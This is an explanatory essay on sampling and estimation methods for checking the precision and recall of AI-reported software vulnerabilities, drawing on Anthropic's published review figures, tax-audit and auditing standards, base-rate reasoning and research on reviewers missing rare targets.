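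*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimates how many dollars of private grants to US universities were for research, using AI labels for 121,070 grant descriptions and human readings of 651. One review policy started with a round of human readings, then favoured descriptions that involved a lot of money and had AI labels that seemed likely to be wrong. With 100 human labels, its typical error was 42% lower than that of sampling in proportion to dollars alone. But pure Neyman allocation did badly when the predictions of AI error were inaccurate, and its margins of error were too narrow unless every description had some minimum chance of selection.

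### Six hundred reviews, three ways

Suppose a programme has reviewed none of the May queue and has time for 600 reviews. Suppose also that 90% of the high-rated findings and 70% of the lower-rated ones are real, so the true precision of the whole queue is 75.4%. The 90% is close to the May figure, but the 70% is invented, and deliberately pessimistic to make the bias easy to see. Finally, suppose that 60% of the high-rated findings and 5% of the others are serious, meaning that a reviewer would rate them critical or high.

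The mixed design in the last column assigns 480 reviews to findings at the top of the queue and 120 to findings drawn at random from the remaining 22,539. About 30 of those 120 will be high-rated. The table shows the result each design would produce on average.

| | Worst-first | Stratified by size | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-rated findings reviewed | 600 | 162 | 510 |
| Lower-rated findings reviewed | 0 | 438 | 90 |
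| Estimated precision of the queue | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Margin (95%) | ±2.3 points | ±3.3 points | ±7.6 points |
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 360 | 119 | 310 |

The margins come from the standard formula for the variance of a stratified estimate:

$$\text{variance} = \sum_h W_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}$$

$W_h$ is a stratum's share of the queue and $n_h$ is the number of reviews it gets. In the stratified design, the high-rated findings contribute 0.00004 to the variance and the lower-rated findings contribute 0.00025. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 3.3 points. Neyman allocation would move 45 more reviews to the lower-rated findings and barely change the margin.

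Worst-first review has the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is the only wrong one, off by more than six times that margin. The margin accounts only for chance variation among the high-rated findings. Checking more findings in worst-first order would shrink the margin, but the estimate would stay near 90% until reviewers reached the lower-rated findings.

In the mixed design, the 480 findings from the top of the queue were certain to be chosen, so each counts once. Each of the 120 randomly chosen findings counts as about 188 findings. If 432 of the 480 and 90 of the 120 are real, the weighted total is about 17,336 real findings, or 75% of the queue. Without the weights, the estimate would be 522 out of 600, or 87%.

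The mixed design finds about 50 fewer serious vulnerabilities than worst-first review, while the stratified design finds about 240 fewer. The mixed design's margin of error is wide, but it is narrow enough to distinguish 75% precision from 90% and would shrink as random reviews accumulated. If the firms had drawn a tenth of their 6,376 reviews at random from the rest of the queue, Anthropic could have estimated the precision of all 37,966 findings to within about three percentage points.

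### How tax inspectors and auditors do it

The US Internal Revenue Service already uses something like the mixed design. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its two kinds of audit. Most audits target returns that seem likely to involve unpaid tax. The others cover a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, and the service uses only these to estimate how much individuals misreport.

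Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover unpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment. They used nine years of the random audits as a stand-in for all taxpayers and gave each method 600 audits a year. Auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random audits. But the estimate of average underpayment from a model trained on those targeted audits was off by 16.4%. When about a tenth of the audits were random, the error fell to 6.1% and the audits still recovered $41.3 million.

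Their preferred method gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection and then applied Horvitz–Thompson weights. It recovered $41.5 million, and its estimates had almost no bias, but they varied about twice as much from run to run as those from purely random audits. Under 2018 guidance, federal agencies had to estimate their improper payments to within three percentage points. The mixed design in the table would not meet that standard, and the stratified design would narrowly miss it.

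Critics of random tax audits object that the audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation, 53% of random audits changed nothing, compared with 37% of targeted audits. The objection is weaker for Anthropic's reviews because the burden would fall on paid reviewers, who could stop false findings before they reached a maintainer. But it applies fully to findings that Anthropic sends to maintainers unchecked.

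Financial auditors distinguish sampling from scanning the accounts for unusual entries. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the US accountants' professional body, explains that a sample is representative if, at a stated level of risk, its results should correspond to those of examining every item in the same way. Scanning is useful, but auditors do not count it as sampling because they cannot project the result onto the other entries. Worst-first triage is much closer to scanning than to sampling.

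Random selection addresses only one source of error. The PCAOB, which regulates US company auditors, distinguishes two kinds of risk in its standard *AS 2315*. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than a full check would. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong. For example, a reviewer who mistakes ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities will do so even in a random sample.

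### When findings share a mistake

Suppose a model wrongly assumes that strangers can edit a program's configuration file, and reports 20 vulnerabilities in the code that reads it. All 20 are false for the same reason, so a reviewer who rejects them learns only one thing about the model's reliability, even though they count as 20 false findings.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent checks that would be equally informative. For clusters of equal size it is roughly

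$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of checks, $m$ is the number in each cluster, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. Take 600 reviews made up of 20 findings from each of 30 projects. With $\rho$ at 0.2, they are worth only 125 independent reviews, and in the worked example a margin of 3.4 points would grow to 7.5. If every project's findings stood or fell together, the 600 reviews would be worth 30.

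Anthropic's findings are clustered. Coopersmith's copy of the May dashboard lists 1,596 reported findings across 281 projects, an average of about six per project, which had risen to between seven and eight by November. Some projects have far more. wolfSSL, FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice account for 37 of the 95 CVE records listed on the dashboard. Carlini and colleagues assign each copy of the model to a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, but copies working on different files can still make the same mistaken assumption.

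A simple random sample of the whole queue avoids this loss of precision because it draws each finding separately. The loss matters when reviewers take projects one at a time, or when someone uses results from a few projects to predict how the model will do on others. Grouping findings by their suspected cause and drawing the groups at random can help. Koomullil treated each distinct grant description as one item for the same reason. One description, "Education", appeared on 45,082 grant records worth $13.9 billion, so misreading it once would have affected all of those records.

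NIST had problems with both selection and clustering in 2008, when it first organised a comparison of tools that scan source code for security weaknesses. Its researchers analysed a small, non-random subset of the tools' warnings, and often did not link warnings that referred to the same weakness. They cautioned that the results might not show how the tools perform in practice. In the next round, in 2009, the researchers analysed some warnings chosen at random and others chosen by human judgement.

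## What a checked sample says about the unchecked rest

Anthropic has twice used the findings people had reviewed to estimate how many critical or high-severity vulnerabilities its models had found in total. Both estimates depend mainly on findings that nobody had reviewed.

### Two extrapolations

Carlini and colleagues published the first estimate in April, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of these reports and were within one level in 98%. The researchers wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, those would include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

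Mythos Preview had rated thousands of unreviewed findings critical or high. Contractors mostly agreed with the ratings they checked. If they would agree as often about the rest, thousands of the unreviewed findings really are serious.

Carlini and colleagues stated that condition and said they could not be certain of the ratings. But the argument also depends on the findings being real, and agreement about severity does not show that they are. A false finding has no correct severity, and the 89% figure came with no count of false reports.

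Anthropic made a more careful estimate in May, after reviewers had examined 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that Mythos Preview had rated critical or high. The reviewers rejected 165 as false, judged 493 real but less serious than rated, and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as critical or high. Applying that rate to all 6,202 gives 3,873, which Anthropic described as "nearly 3,900" serious vulnerabilities.

This estimate accounts for false findings and exaggerated ratings, but reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of the 3,873. The other 2,779 are a prediction about 4,450 unreviewed findings, which is correct only if those are confirmed at the same rate as the 1,752 already reviewed.

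There is some reason to expect that a smaller share of the unreviewed findings would still count as serious after review. If the firms also reviewed the most severe findings first within this group, the reviewed findings included a disproportionately large share of those rated critical. A critical finding has to drop two levels to stop counting as serious, whereas a high-rated one has to drop only one.

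### Chance error and selection error

Reviewers who draw findings at random may get an unusually good or bad set. This is chance error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Selection error arises when the way people choose the sample makes it differ from the rest, and a larger sample chosen the same way may not help much.

A confidence interval allows only for chance error. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of random samples. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ findings, the usual approximation is

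$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 89% of 198 reports, this gives a range of roughly 84% to 93%. For November's confirmed share of 94.2% of 6,376 findings, the range is 93.7% to 94.8%. The margin on May's figure of 3,873 vulnerabilities would be only about 120, because reviewers had already settled more than a quarter of the cases.

Reviewers did not draw at random from the whole queue, so the three intervals are not reliable guides to the unreviewed findings. With random sampling they would be reasonable guides, though still somewhat too narrow because findings from the same project tend to share mistakes. The 94.2% is exact for the 6,376 findings that the firms examined, but its narrow interval is not evidence about the other 31,590.

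The size of the selection error depends on two things:

$$\text{selection error} = (1-f)(p_r - p_u)$$

Here $f$ is the share of findings reviewed, and $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the precision of the reviewed and unreviewed findings. In November, 83.2% of the findings were unreviewed. If their precision were 20 points lower than the reviewed findings' 94.2%, the reviewed figure would overstate the precision of the whole queue by 16.6 points, about 29 times the margin for chance error. The selection error would exceed that margin even if the difference were only 0.7 points.

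### How the estimates have held up

Extrapolations like these are forecasts of what reviewers will find, so later reviews can test them.

The April agreement rate did not hold up well. A finding stays serious when a contractor agrees exactly with its critical or high rating, so if contractors agreed with 89% of such ratings, at least 89% of the findings should have stayed serious. By May, reviewers had judged 1,587 of the findings with those ratings to be real, and only 69% of these stayed serious. The gap is far too large to be chance. Applying the April rate to May's 6,202 findings would have predicted about 5,520 serious vulnerabilities, over 40% more than Anthropic's May estimate.

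Anthropic did not explain the difference. The 198 reports may have included lower-rated ones on which agreement was easier, or they may have been unusually clear cases. The contractors may also have become stricter.

"Thousands" of serious vulnerabilities is still a safe conclusion, mostly because the word is vague. Even if only 21% of the 4,450 unreviewed findings were serious, the total would exceed 2,000. The April claim of over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities is much less certain. The severity comparison on Anthropic's November dashboard covers 1,868 findings, of which the firms had rated 189 critical. But that comparison leaves out most of the reviewed findings, and the April claim also covered commercial software, so the claim could still be true.

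May's confirmed share, 90.8% across all severities, predicted later results better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and confirmed 4,576. They had therefore reviewed 3,108 more since May and confirmed 2,850 of them, or 91.7%. A prediction based on the May rate would have been off by 27 findings. This is good evidence about the findings that were next in line for review, but weaker evidence about those at the back of the queue.

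The November rate is harder to test because the number of rejected findings fell from 432 to 367, even though the firms had reviewed 1,368 more findings. If they had confirmed all of those and changed nothing else, the rate would have been 93.2%, not 94.2%. So at least 65 earlier rejections must have become confirmations or dropped out of the count. Anthropic may have removed duplicates here, as it did from three other totals in that update, but it doesn't mention this in its notes.

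### Bounds that assume nothing about the rest

A reviewer can avoid guessing about the unreviewed findings by calculating the precision of the whole queue twice, first counting every unreviewed finding as false and then counting every one as real. If the existing verdicts are right, the true precision lies between the two results. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski.

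By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 of 37,966 findings and rejected 367. A full review would confirm between 15.8% of the findings, if the firms rejected all the rest, and 99.0%, if they confirmed all the rest. The gap between these bounds always equals the unreviewed share. For the August row, the table uses Garrity's September count as the total.

| | Findings | Confirmed | Rejected | Lower bound | Upper bound |
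|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,726 | 174 | 7.5% | 99.2% |
| 26 August | 26,153 | 4,576 | 432 | 17.5% | 98.3% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,009 | 367 | 15.8% | 99.0% |

The bounds were slightly further apart in November than in August, despite the extra reviews, because the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. The same method gives bounds of 1,094 and 5,544 for the number of serious vulnerabilities among May's 6,202 findings.

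Worst-case bounds can still fail if reviewers change their minds. On 9 November, while the curl team was working through its 45 findings from OSS-Scanner, Garrity counted six confirmed vulnerabilities and 19 rejections in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Based on those counts, the final confirmed share should have been between 13% and 58%. Nine days later, Stenberg published a final tally of five confirmed out of 45, or 11%, just below the lower bound. Either the team had reversed a verdict or the two counts covered slightly different reports.

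The range for November is too wide to be much use, and narrowing it requires an assumption about the 31,590 unreviewed findings. The table shows the effect of several such assumptions.

| Assumption about the unreviewed findings | Precision of the whole queue |
|---|---|
| None | 16% to 99% |
| They are no more precise than the reviewed ones | 16% to 94% |
| At least half are real | 57% to 99% |
| Their precision is within 10 points of the reviewed ones' | 86% to 99% |
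| They are exactly as precise as the reviewed ones | 94% |

The few lower-rated findings that reviewers saw in May did slightly better than the high-rated ones, so it may not be safe to assume that the unreviewed findings are at most as precise as the reviewed ones. That assumption also wouldn't change the lower bound.

The assumption that at least half are real is easier to defend. The precision of the whole queue would be below 50% only if fewer than 41% of the unreviewed findings were real. Earlier in 2026, roughly 60% of the reports that curl received from all sources described at least an ordinary bug, and the share was much higher in Anthropic's batch. So most of the queue probably describes real flaws, but there is too little evidence to tell whether the share is closer to 75% or 94%.

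curl's batch is useful here because the team judged all 45 findings, which rules out selection error within the batch. The difficulty is that it comes from one unusually well-tested project. If the 31,590 unreviewed findings were just like it, about 28,800 of them would describe real problems but only about 3,500 would be vulnerabilities by curl's standard. In this case, the definition of a confirmed finding matters far more than chance error.

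More evidence of this kind could come from OSS-Scanner, which Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced in October. Enrolled projects receive reports that nobody has reviewed, so any project that judges its whole batch provides a result that isn't skewed by checking the worst findings first. However, projects choose whether to enrol, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service's guide for maintainers, describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. Such projects may have fewer serious flaws left to find than the rest of the queue.

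### When reviewers find no errors

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen findings and all of them are real, some of the unchecked findings could still be false, because a sample of 300 can easily miss uncommon errors.

If a share $p$ of the findings is false, the chance that $n$ random checks turn up no false ones is $(1-p)^n$. The largest error rate still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

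$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 300 clean checks, that limit is about 1%.

Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs, which by the rule of three is consistent with an error rate of up to 2.7%, or about one false finding in 37. That limit applies only to similar findings, which here were memory errors that a tool had already caught. It also assumes the 112 were a random sample of such findings, which Anthropic has not said.

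One error in $n$ checks raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$. The firms reject about 6% of the findings they review, so the rule of three cannot help estimate overall precision in Anthropic's programme. It is more useful for limiting how common a particular kind of error could be when reviewers have never seen one.

Showing that such an error affects fewer than one finding in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random checks that turn up no instances of it. The firms averaged about 27 reviews a day between May and November, so these checks would take them nearly four months and leave no time for worst-first review.

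### Why rare errors escape

A few errors can matter a lot even when they barely affect precision. For example, the model might rate a critical vulnerability low, which would put it at the back of the queue. A suggested patch might also create a new vulnerability, as one of the patches in curl's batch would have.

Suppose that ten of the 31,590 unreviewed findings contain an error of this kind, and that reviewers check 500 at random. Each of the ten has a 1.6% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that reviewers see at least one is

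$$1-\left(1-\frac{500}{31{,}590}\right)^{10} \approx 0.15$$

The 500 checks would miss all ten errors about 85% of the time. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after 500 clean checks is 0.6%, which would allow about 190 such errors in the backlog.

Reviewers would need about 2,100 random checks for an even chance of finding at least one of the ten, and about 8,200 for a 95% chance, which is more than the firms had completed by November. If there were only one such error, they would have to check 95% of the backlog for that same 95% chance.

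These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise the error when they see it. If they catch it only 80% of the time, the chance that 500 checks reveal at least one of the ten errors falls from 15% to 12%. A programme could measure how often reviewers miss errors by placing known ones among the findings.

Random checks can estimate what fraction of the findings in a queue are correct, but they are poorly suited to finding a few disastrous errors among them. Finding those errors requires a targeted search or a test that is practical to run on every finding. For example, a project could run its own test suite on every suggested patch, although the tests might not cover the vulnerability that a bad patch introduces.

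### What the later figures answer

Several critics questioned Anthropic's estimates when they came out, and the figures published since then settle some of their objections.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected in April that the claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities rested on just 198 reviews. The objection was fair at the time, but by May reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious vulnerabilities without extrapolation.

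Tom's Hardware also doubted that attackers could exploit many of the flaws, citing a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg that Anthropic itself thought would be hard to exploit. The later figures only partly answer this doubt, because a severity rating is an expert's judgement of a flaw's impact, not a demonstrated attack. Garrity reported in November that attackers had exploited the flaws in only two of the 442 CVE records he attributes to Anthropic. That count doesn't settle the question either, because attackers may ignore flaws they could exploit.

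Part of the Tom's Hardware case rests on a misreading. Tom's Hardware contrasts the claim of thousands of findings with a test in which Mythos Preview produced about 600 crashes and ten severe results across "over 7,000 open source software stacks". The test covered roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program, in about 1,000 projects. It was a benchmark for comparing models, separate from the search that produced the thousands of findings.

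The steady rate between May and August weakens Echo's objection that the 90.8% might describe only the best candidates. If the firms had started with the findings most likely to be real, the confirmed share should have dropped as they worked down the queue, unless new findings that were just as likely to be real kept joining it. Echo also complained, according to Help Net Security, that Anthropic had not published the accuracy of the other 21,119. That complaint still stands, because by November the firms had reviewed more findings but had not published a result from a random sample of the rest.

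In November, Garrity repeated his September objection with larger numbers. The confirmed share had risen even as Anthropic marked 1,654 entries on its ledger as duplicates and withdrew 419. The earlier reply still applies, because a duplicate or withdrawn finding was not necessarily false. Garrity also takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic uses that label only for repeats of its own findings.

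The duplicates are a bigger problem for the extrapolations. Garrity divides them by all 37,966 findings and gets 4.4%, but Anthropic labels duplicates only among the 7,349 entries on its ledger, so the relevant share is 23%. At that rate, the 3,873 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic projected in May would include only about 3,000 distinct ones. The true reduction could be much smaller, because the ledger includes many findings that went to maintainers without a firm's review.

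Security expert Bruce Schneier and co-author David Lie raised the objection that has held up best. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April, they called the 89% agreement impressive but incomplete, because nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Without that rate, they argued, readers could not tell whether Anthropic's showcased examples were representative.

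The firms' rejection rates, 9.2% in May and 5.8% in November, apply only to findings that Anthropic chose to send them. Before findings were sent, Carlini and colleagues had a final copy of the model check whether each report was "real and interesting". Anthropic's glossary defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced "before any triage". If candidates are counted before the model's check, the backlog includes findings that the model would discard.

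Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview produces fewer false positives than earlier models. It relied partly on favourable comments from curl and the internet company Cloudflare. Those comments suggest an improvement but do not give a false-positive rate.

After the May update, Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security). He did not identify a particular error. Anthropic has since published many more details, but outsiders still cannot study the findings the firms rejected, which would be the best guide to the kinds of errors the model makes.

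Schneier and Lie also expect models like Mythos Preview to do worse on software unlike their training data, such as the software used in medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. Anthropic's published counts come from open-source projects, many of them widely used, so even a random sample of Anthropic's queue would not test this expectation. Someone would have to run the model on those other kinds of software and check a sample of the results.

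## Base rates, false alarms and missed findings

An AI model's precision depends on its skill and on the base rate, the share of candidates that are real before anyone filters them. A model could judge medical-device software as well as it judges open-source libraries and still have much lower precision there if the base rate is lower. Precision also doesn't measure how many real flaws the model missed or rejected.

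### From base rate to precision

Consider a filter that passes some of an AI system's candidates on to reviewers and drops the rest. Its detection rate, $d$, is the share of real flaws that it passes. Its false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of false candidates that it passes. If the base rate is $b$, Bayes' theorem gives the precision of whatever gets through:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

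The numerator counts the real flaws that pass, and the denominator adds the false candidates that pass with them.

Suppose the filter passes 90% of real flaws and 5% of false candidates. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are real, it passes 450 real ones and 25 false ones, so its precision is about 95%. If only 50 are real, its pass rates are unchanged, but it passes 45 real ones and about 48 false ones, so its precision drops to about 49%.

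| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 82% | 67% | 49% | 15% |

If one candidate in twenty is real, a filter with the same detection rate can reach the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard only if it passes no more than about 0.3% of the false candidates.

Precision measured on one pool of candidates may not hold on another with a different base rate. A heavily audited program like curl has fewer vulnerabilities left to find, which lowers the base rate. A stricter definition of a vulnerability also lowers it. The base rate can also fall over time within one project, because each fix removes a real flaw, while a model that mistakes documented behaviour for a flaw will probably repeat the mistake on the next scan unless someone gives it the earlier verdicts.

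Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about software that watches a computer network for attacks. In its example, a small site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so only two records in 100,000 belong to an attack. If the software catches all of them and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, only about 66% of its alarms are real. That share falls to 58% if the software catches only 70% of the attack records, and to about 2% if it catches them all but raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

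*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a real example that is at least as extreme, a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or roughly two to thirteen a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the behaviour they were designed to detect, but that behaviour had a legitimate business explanation. Similarly, many of curl's AI findings described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

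AI findings have a much higher base rate than log records, because a model normally proposes a candidate only where something looks wrong. The formula still applies to them, but with different percentages from Axelsson's.

### Reviewers as imperfect tests

Reviewers also pass some findings and reject others, so they have a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of their own. Even the worst-case bounds on the precision of Anthropic's queue take the firms' verdicts as correct. If a share $p$ of the findings is real, the share that reviewers confirm is $o = pd + (1-p)f$. Solving for $p$ gives

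$$p = \frac{o-f}{d-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its use in medicine to correct estimates of how common a disease is when the test's error rates are known.

Suppose the firms confirm 99% of real findings but also half of the false ones. The observed confirmation rate of 94.2% would then correspond to a true precision of (0.942 − 0.5) / (0.99 − 0.5), or about 90%, and about 310 of the 6,009 confirmed findings would be false. The next table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies the false-alarm rate.

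| Share of false findings that reviewers confirm | True precision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 47% |

The correction is small unless reviewers confirm most of the false findings. That would be surprising at firms whose job includes reproducing each issue, but Anthropic's dashboard doesn't report their false-alarm rate. If reviewers confirm real findings more often than false ones, the formula implies that they confirm at least about 94% of the real ones, because the overall share of findings confirmed could not otherwise be so high.

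When the two rates are close together, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this problem when AI systems grade other AI systems. With the firms' figures, the margin for chance error is about 0.6 percentage points. Even if both rates were known exactly, it would grow to 1.2 points if reviewers confirmed half of the false findings, and to more than six points if they confirmed 90%.

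In practice, someone has to estimate the rates. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from one false positive among 32 women without HIV.

Anthropic could measure the firms' false-alarm rate by planting findings it knows to be false, such as ones maintainers have already rejected for clear reasons. If reviewers confirmed half of 30 planted findings, the corrected precision would be somewhere between about 85% and 93%. With 300 planted findings, the range would narrow to 89% to 91%. At their pace in recent months, the firms would take about eleven days to review 300 findings.

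### People miss what they rarely see

The correction assumes that reviewers make errors at the same rate in the test as in their normal work. Research on visual search suggests that this rate depends on how often people see the thing they are looking for.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

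Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a single session, in which half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew that the second was an experiment, but that would more naturally have made them more careful in the first, when they thought all the scans came from current patients.

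*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 29 publications, found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before saying that one is present, but do not become worse at telling targets from other items. This shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some studies with weak results may have gone unpublished.

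False findings are rare in the firms' queue, because reviewers reject only about 6% of what they see. If the effect carries over, reviewers will confirm findings too readily, and a test in which half the findings are false will make them look more careful than they are. Planted findings should therefore arrive slowly, as the mammograms did. A maintainer who sees few real vulnerabilities has the opposite problem and may dismiss one that matters. The effect may not be as large in triage, though, because a reviewer can spend hours reproducing a finding and often learns the maintainer's verdict much later, if at all.

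Some kinds of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers recognised only 27% of the very rare errors they checked, 500 random checks of Anthropic's backlog would have about a 4% chance of revealing at least one of ten such errors in it. With perfect reviewers, the chance would be 15%.

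There is less direct evidence from security work. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers at a university judged simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the 50 alarms were false for one group, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other. Both groups caught similar shares of the real attacks, with medians of 83% and 86%. But of the alarms they passed on for investigation, a median of 80% were real in the first group, compared with 33% in the second.

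Bayes' theorem accounts for most of that difference. Judging by its medians, the first group passed on about 83% of real alarms and 21% of false ones. If 86% of the alarms were false, people with those rates would have a precision of about 39%. The second group's median precision was a little lower than this, and its average was a little higher, at 42%. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly, so there is little sign that the extra false alarms made people worse at judging. They did make people slower, at 21 seconds per alarm compared with 16.

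The experiment doesn't rule out a low-prevalence effect in security, since real attacks made up 14% of the alarms even in the second group. In an earlier study the paper cites, by Sawyer and Hancock, people looked for malicious emails, and the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

Besides measuring reviewers' errors, planting known cases might keep reviewers alert, but the evidence for this is weak. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that much of the research has found it hard to reduce this effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not lead to more cancers being caught than having two people read each scan.

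### Flaws that never reach a reviewer

In the earlier invented example, an AI system reported 30 of a program's 50 real vulnerabilities, a recall of 60%. If the program had contained 500 and the system had reported the same 30, recall would have been 6%. Reviewers would have reached the same verdicts in both cases, because they see only what the system reports.

A real flaw can go unreported because the model never notices it or because a later filter discards it. In Anthropic's pipeline, the model itself filters the reports in a final check. The firms' 94.2% figure does not depend on how many real vulnerabilities that check discarded.

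The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover these losses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged nothing in a batch of another AI system's work, though people confirmed 23 defects in it. When the observed share is zero, the corrected share is zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates.

Filters also tend to become stricter. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alarm in specified circumstances. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64% would also have let an attacker avoid the alarm by choosing a suitable filename. The same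 pressure applies to filters for AI findings, because maintainers complain about the false reports they receive but don't know which real ones were filtered out.

### Sampling the discards

The most direct way to find out what a filter loses is to check a random sample of what it discards. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2026), in *TIBlender*, did this for an AI system that reads social media and writes reports about current cyberattacks. Over 31 days, the system sorted 873,973 posts into 184,240 clusters, each meant to cover one attack campaign. It dropped 172,683 clusters because an AI model had rated them low severity. After two AI judges assessed the rest, it dropped another 3,269 and turned the remaining 8,288 into reports.

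Two security engineers checked 1,000 random clusters from each of the two discarded sets. They found six real threats (0.6%) among the low-severity clusters and nine (0.9%) among those the judges had rejected.

Those low rates still imply many missed threats, because the system discarded about 21 low-severity clusters for every report it wrote. At 0.6%, the low-severity discards would contain about 1,040 real threats, and the judges' discards would add about 30. The engineers also checked 1,000 of the reports and found that 98% described real threats, which implies about 8,120 real threats across all the reports. So the two filters together kept roughly 88% of the real threats that reached them. Given the researchers' margin of half a percentage point on the 0.6%, the true figure could be from about 81% to 98%.

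Axelsson noticed the same effect in alarms for network attacks. When attacks are very rare, even a poor detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm. The share of discarded findings that were correctly discarded is therefore a poor measure of recall.

The range would have been narrower if the engineers had drawn most of their 2,000 checks from the low-severity discards, which outnumbered the judges' discards by 53 to one. Nakano and colleagues did not measure how many threats the system missed earlier, while collecting and grouping posts.

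Checking a sample of the items a tool did not flag can also reveal kinds of errors it misses. In *SECDRIFT*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) used two automated scanners to look for nine kinds of flaw in code written by AI models. For six of the nine, the scanners flagged nothing. The researchers then read 15 randomly chosen programs from each of these six categories, 90 in all, and judged 24 (26.7%) to be vulnerable.

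The missed flaws were concentrated in a few categories. Of the 15 programs that could have contained cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, 14 did. Seven of 15 had weak cryptography. In two other categories, all 15 programs were secure. The overall 26.7% covers only categories in which the scanners found nothing and gives each the same weight, so it is not an estimate for AI-written code in general. A sample should cover each kind of flaw separately, because an average across all discards could hide a blind spot in one category.

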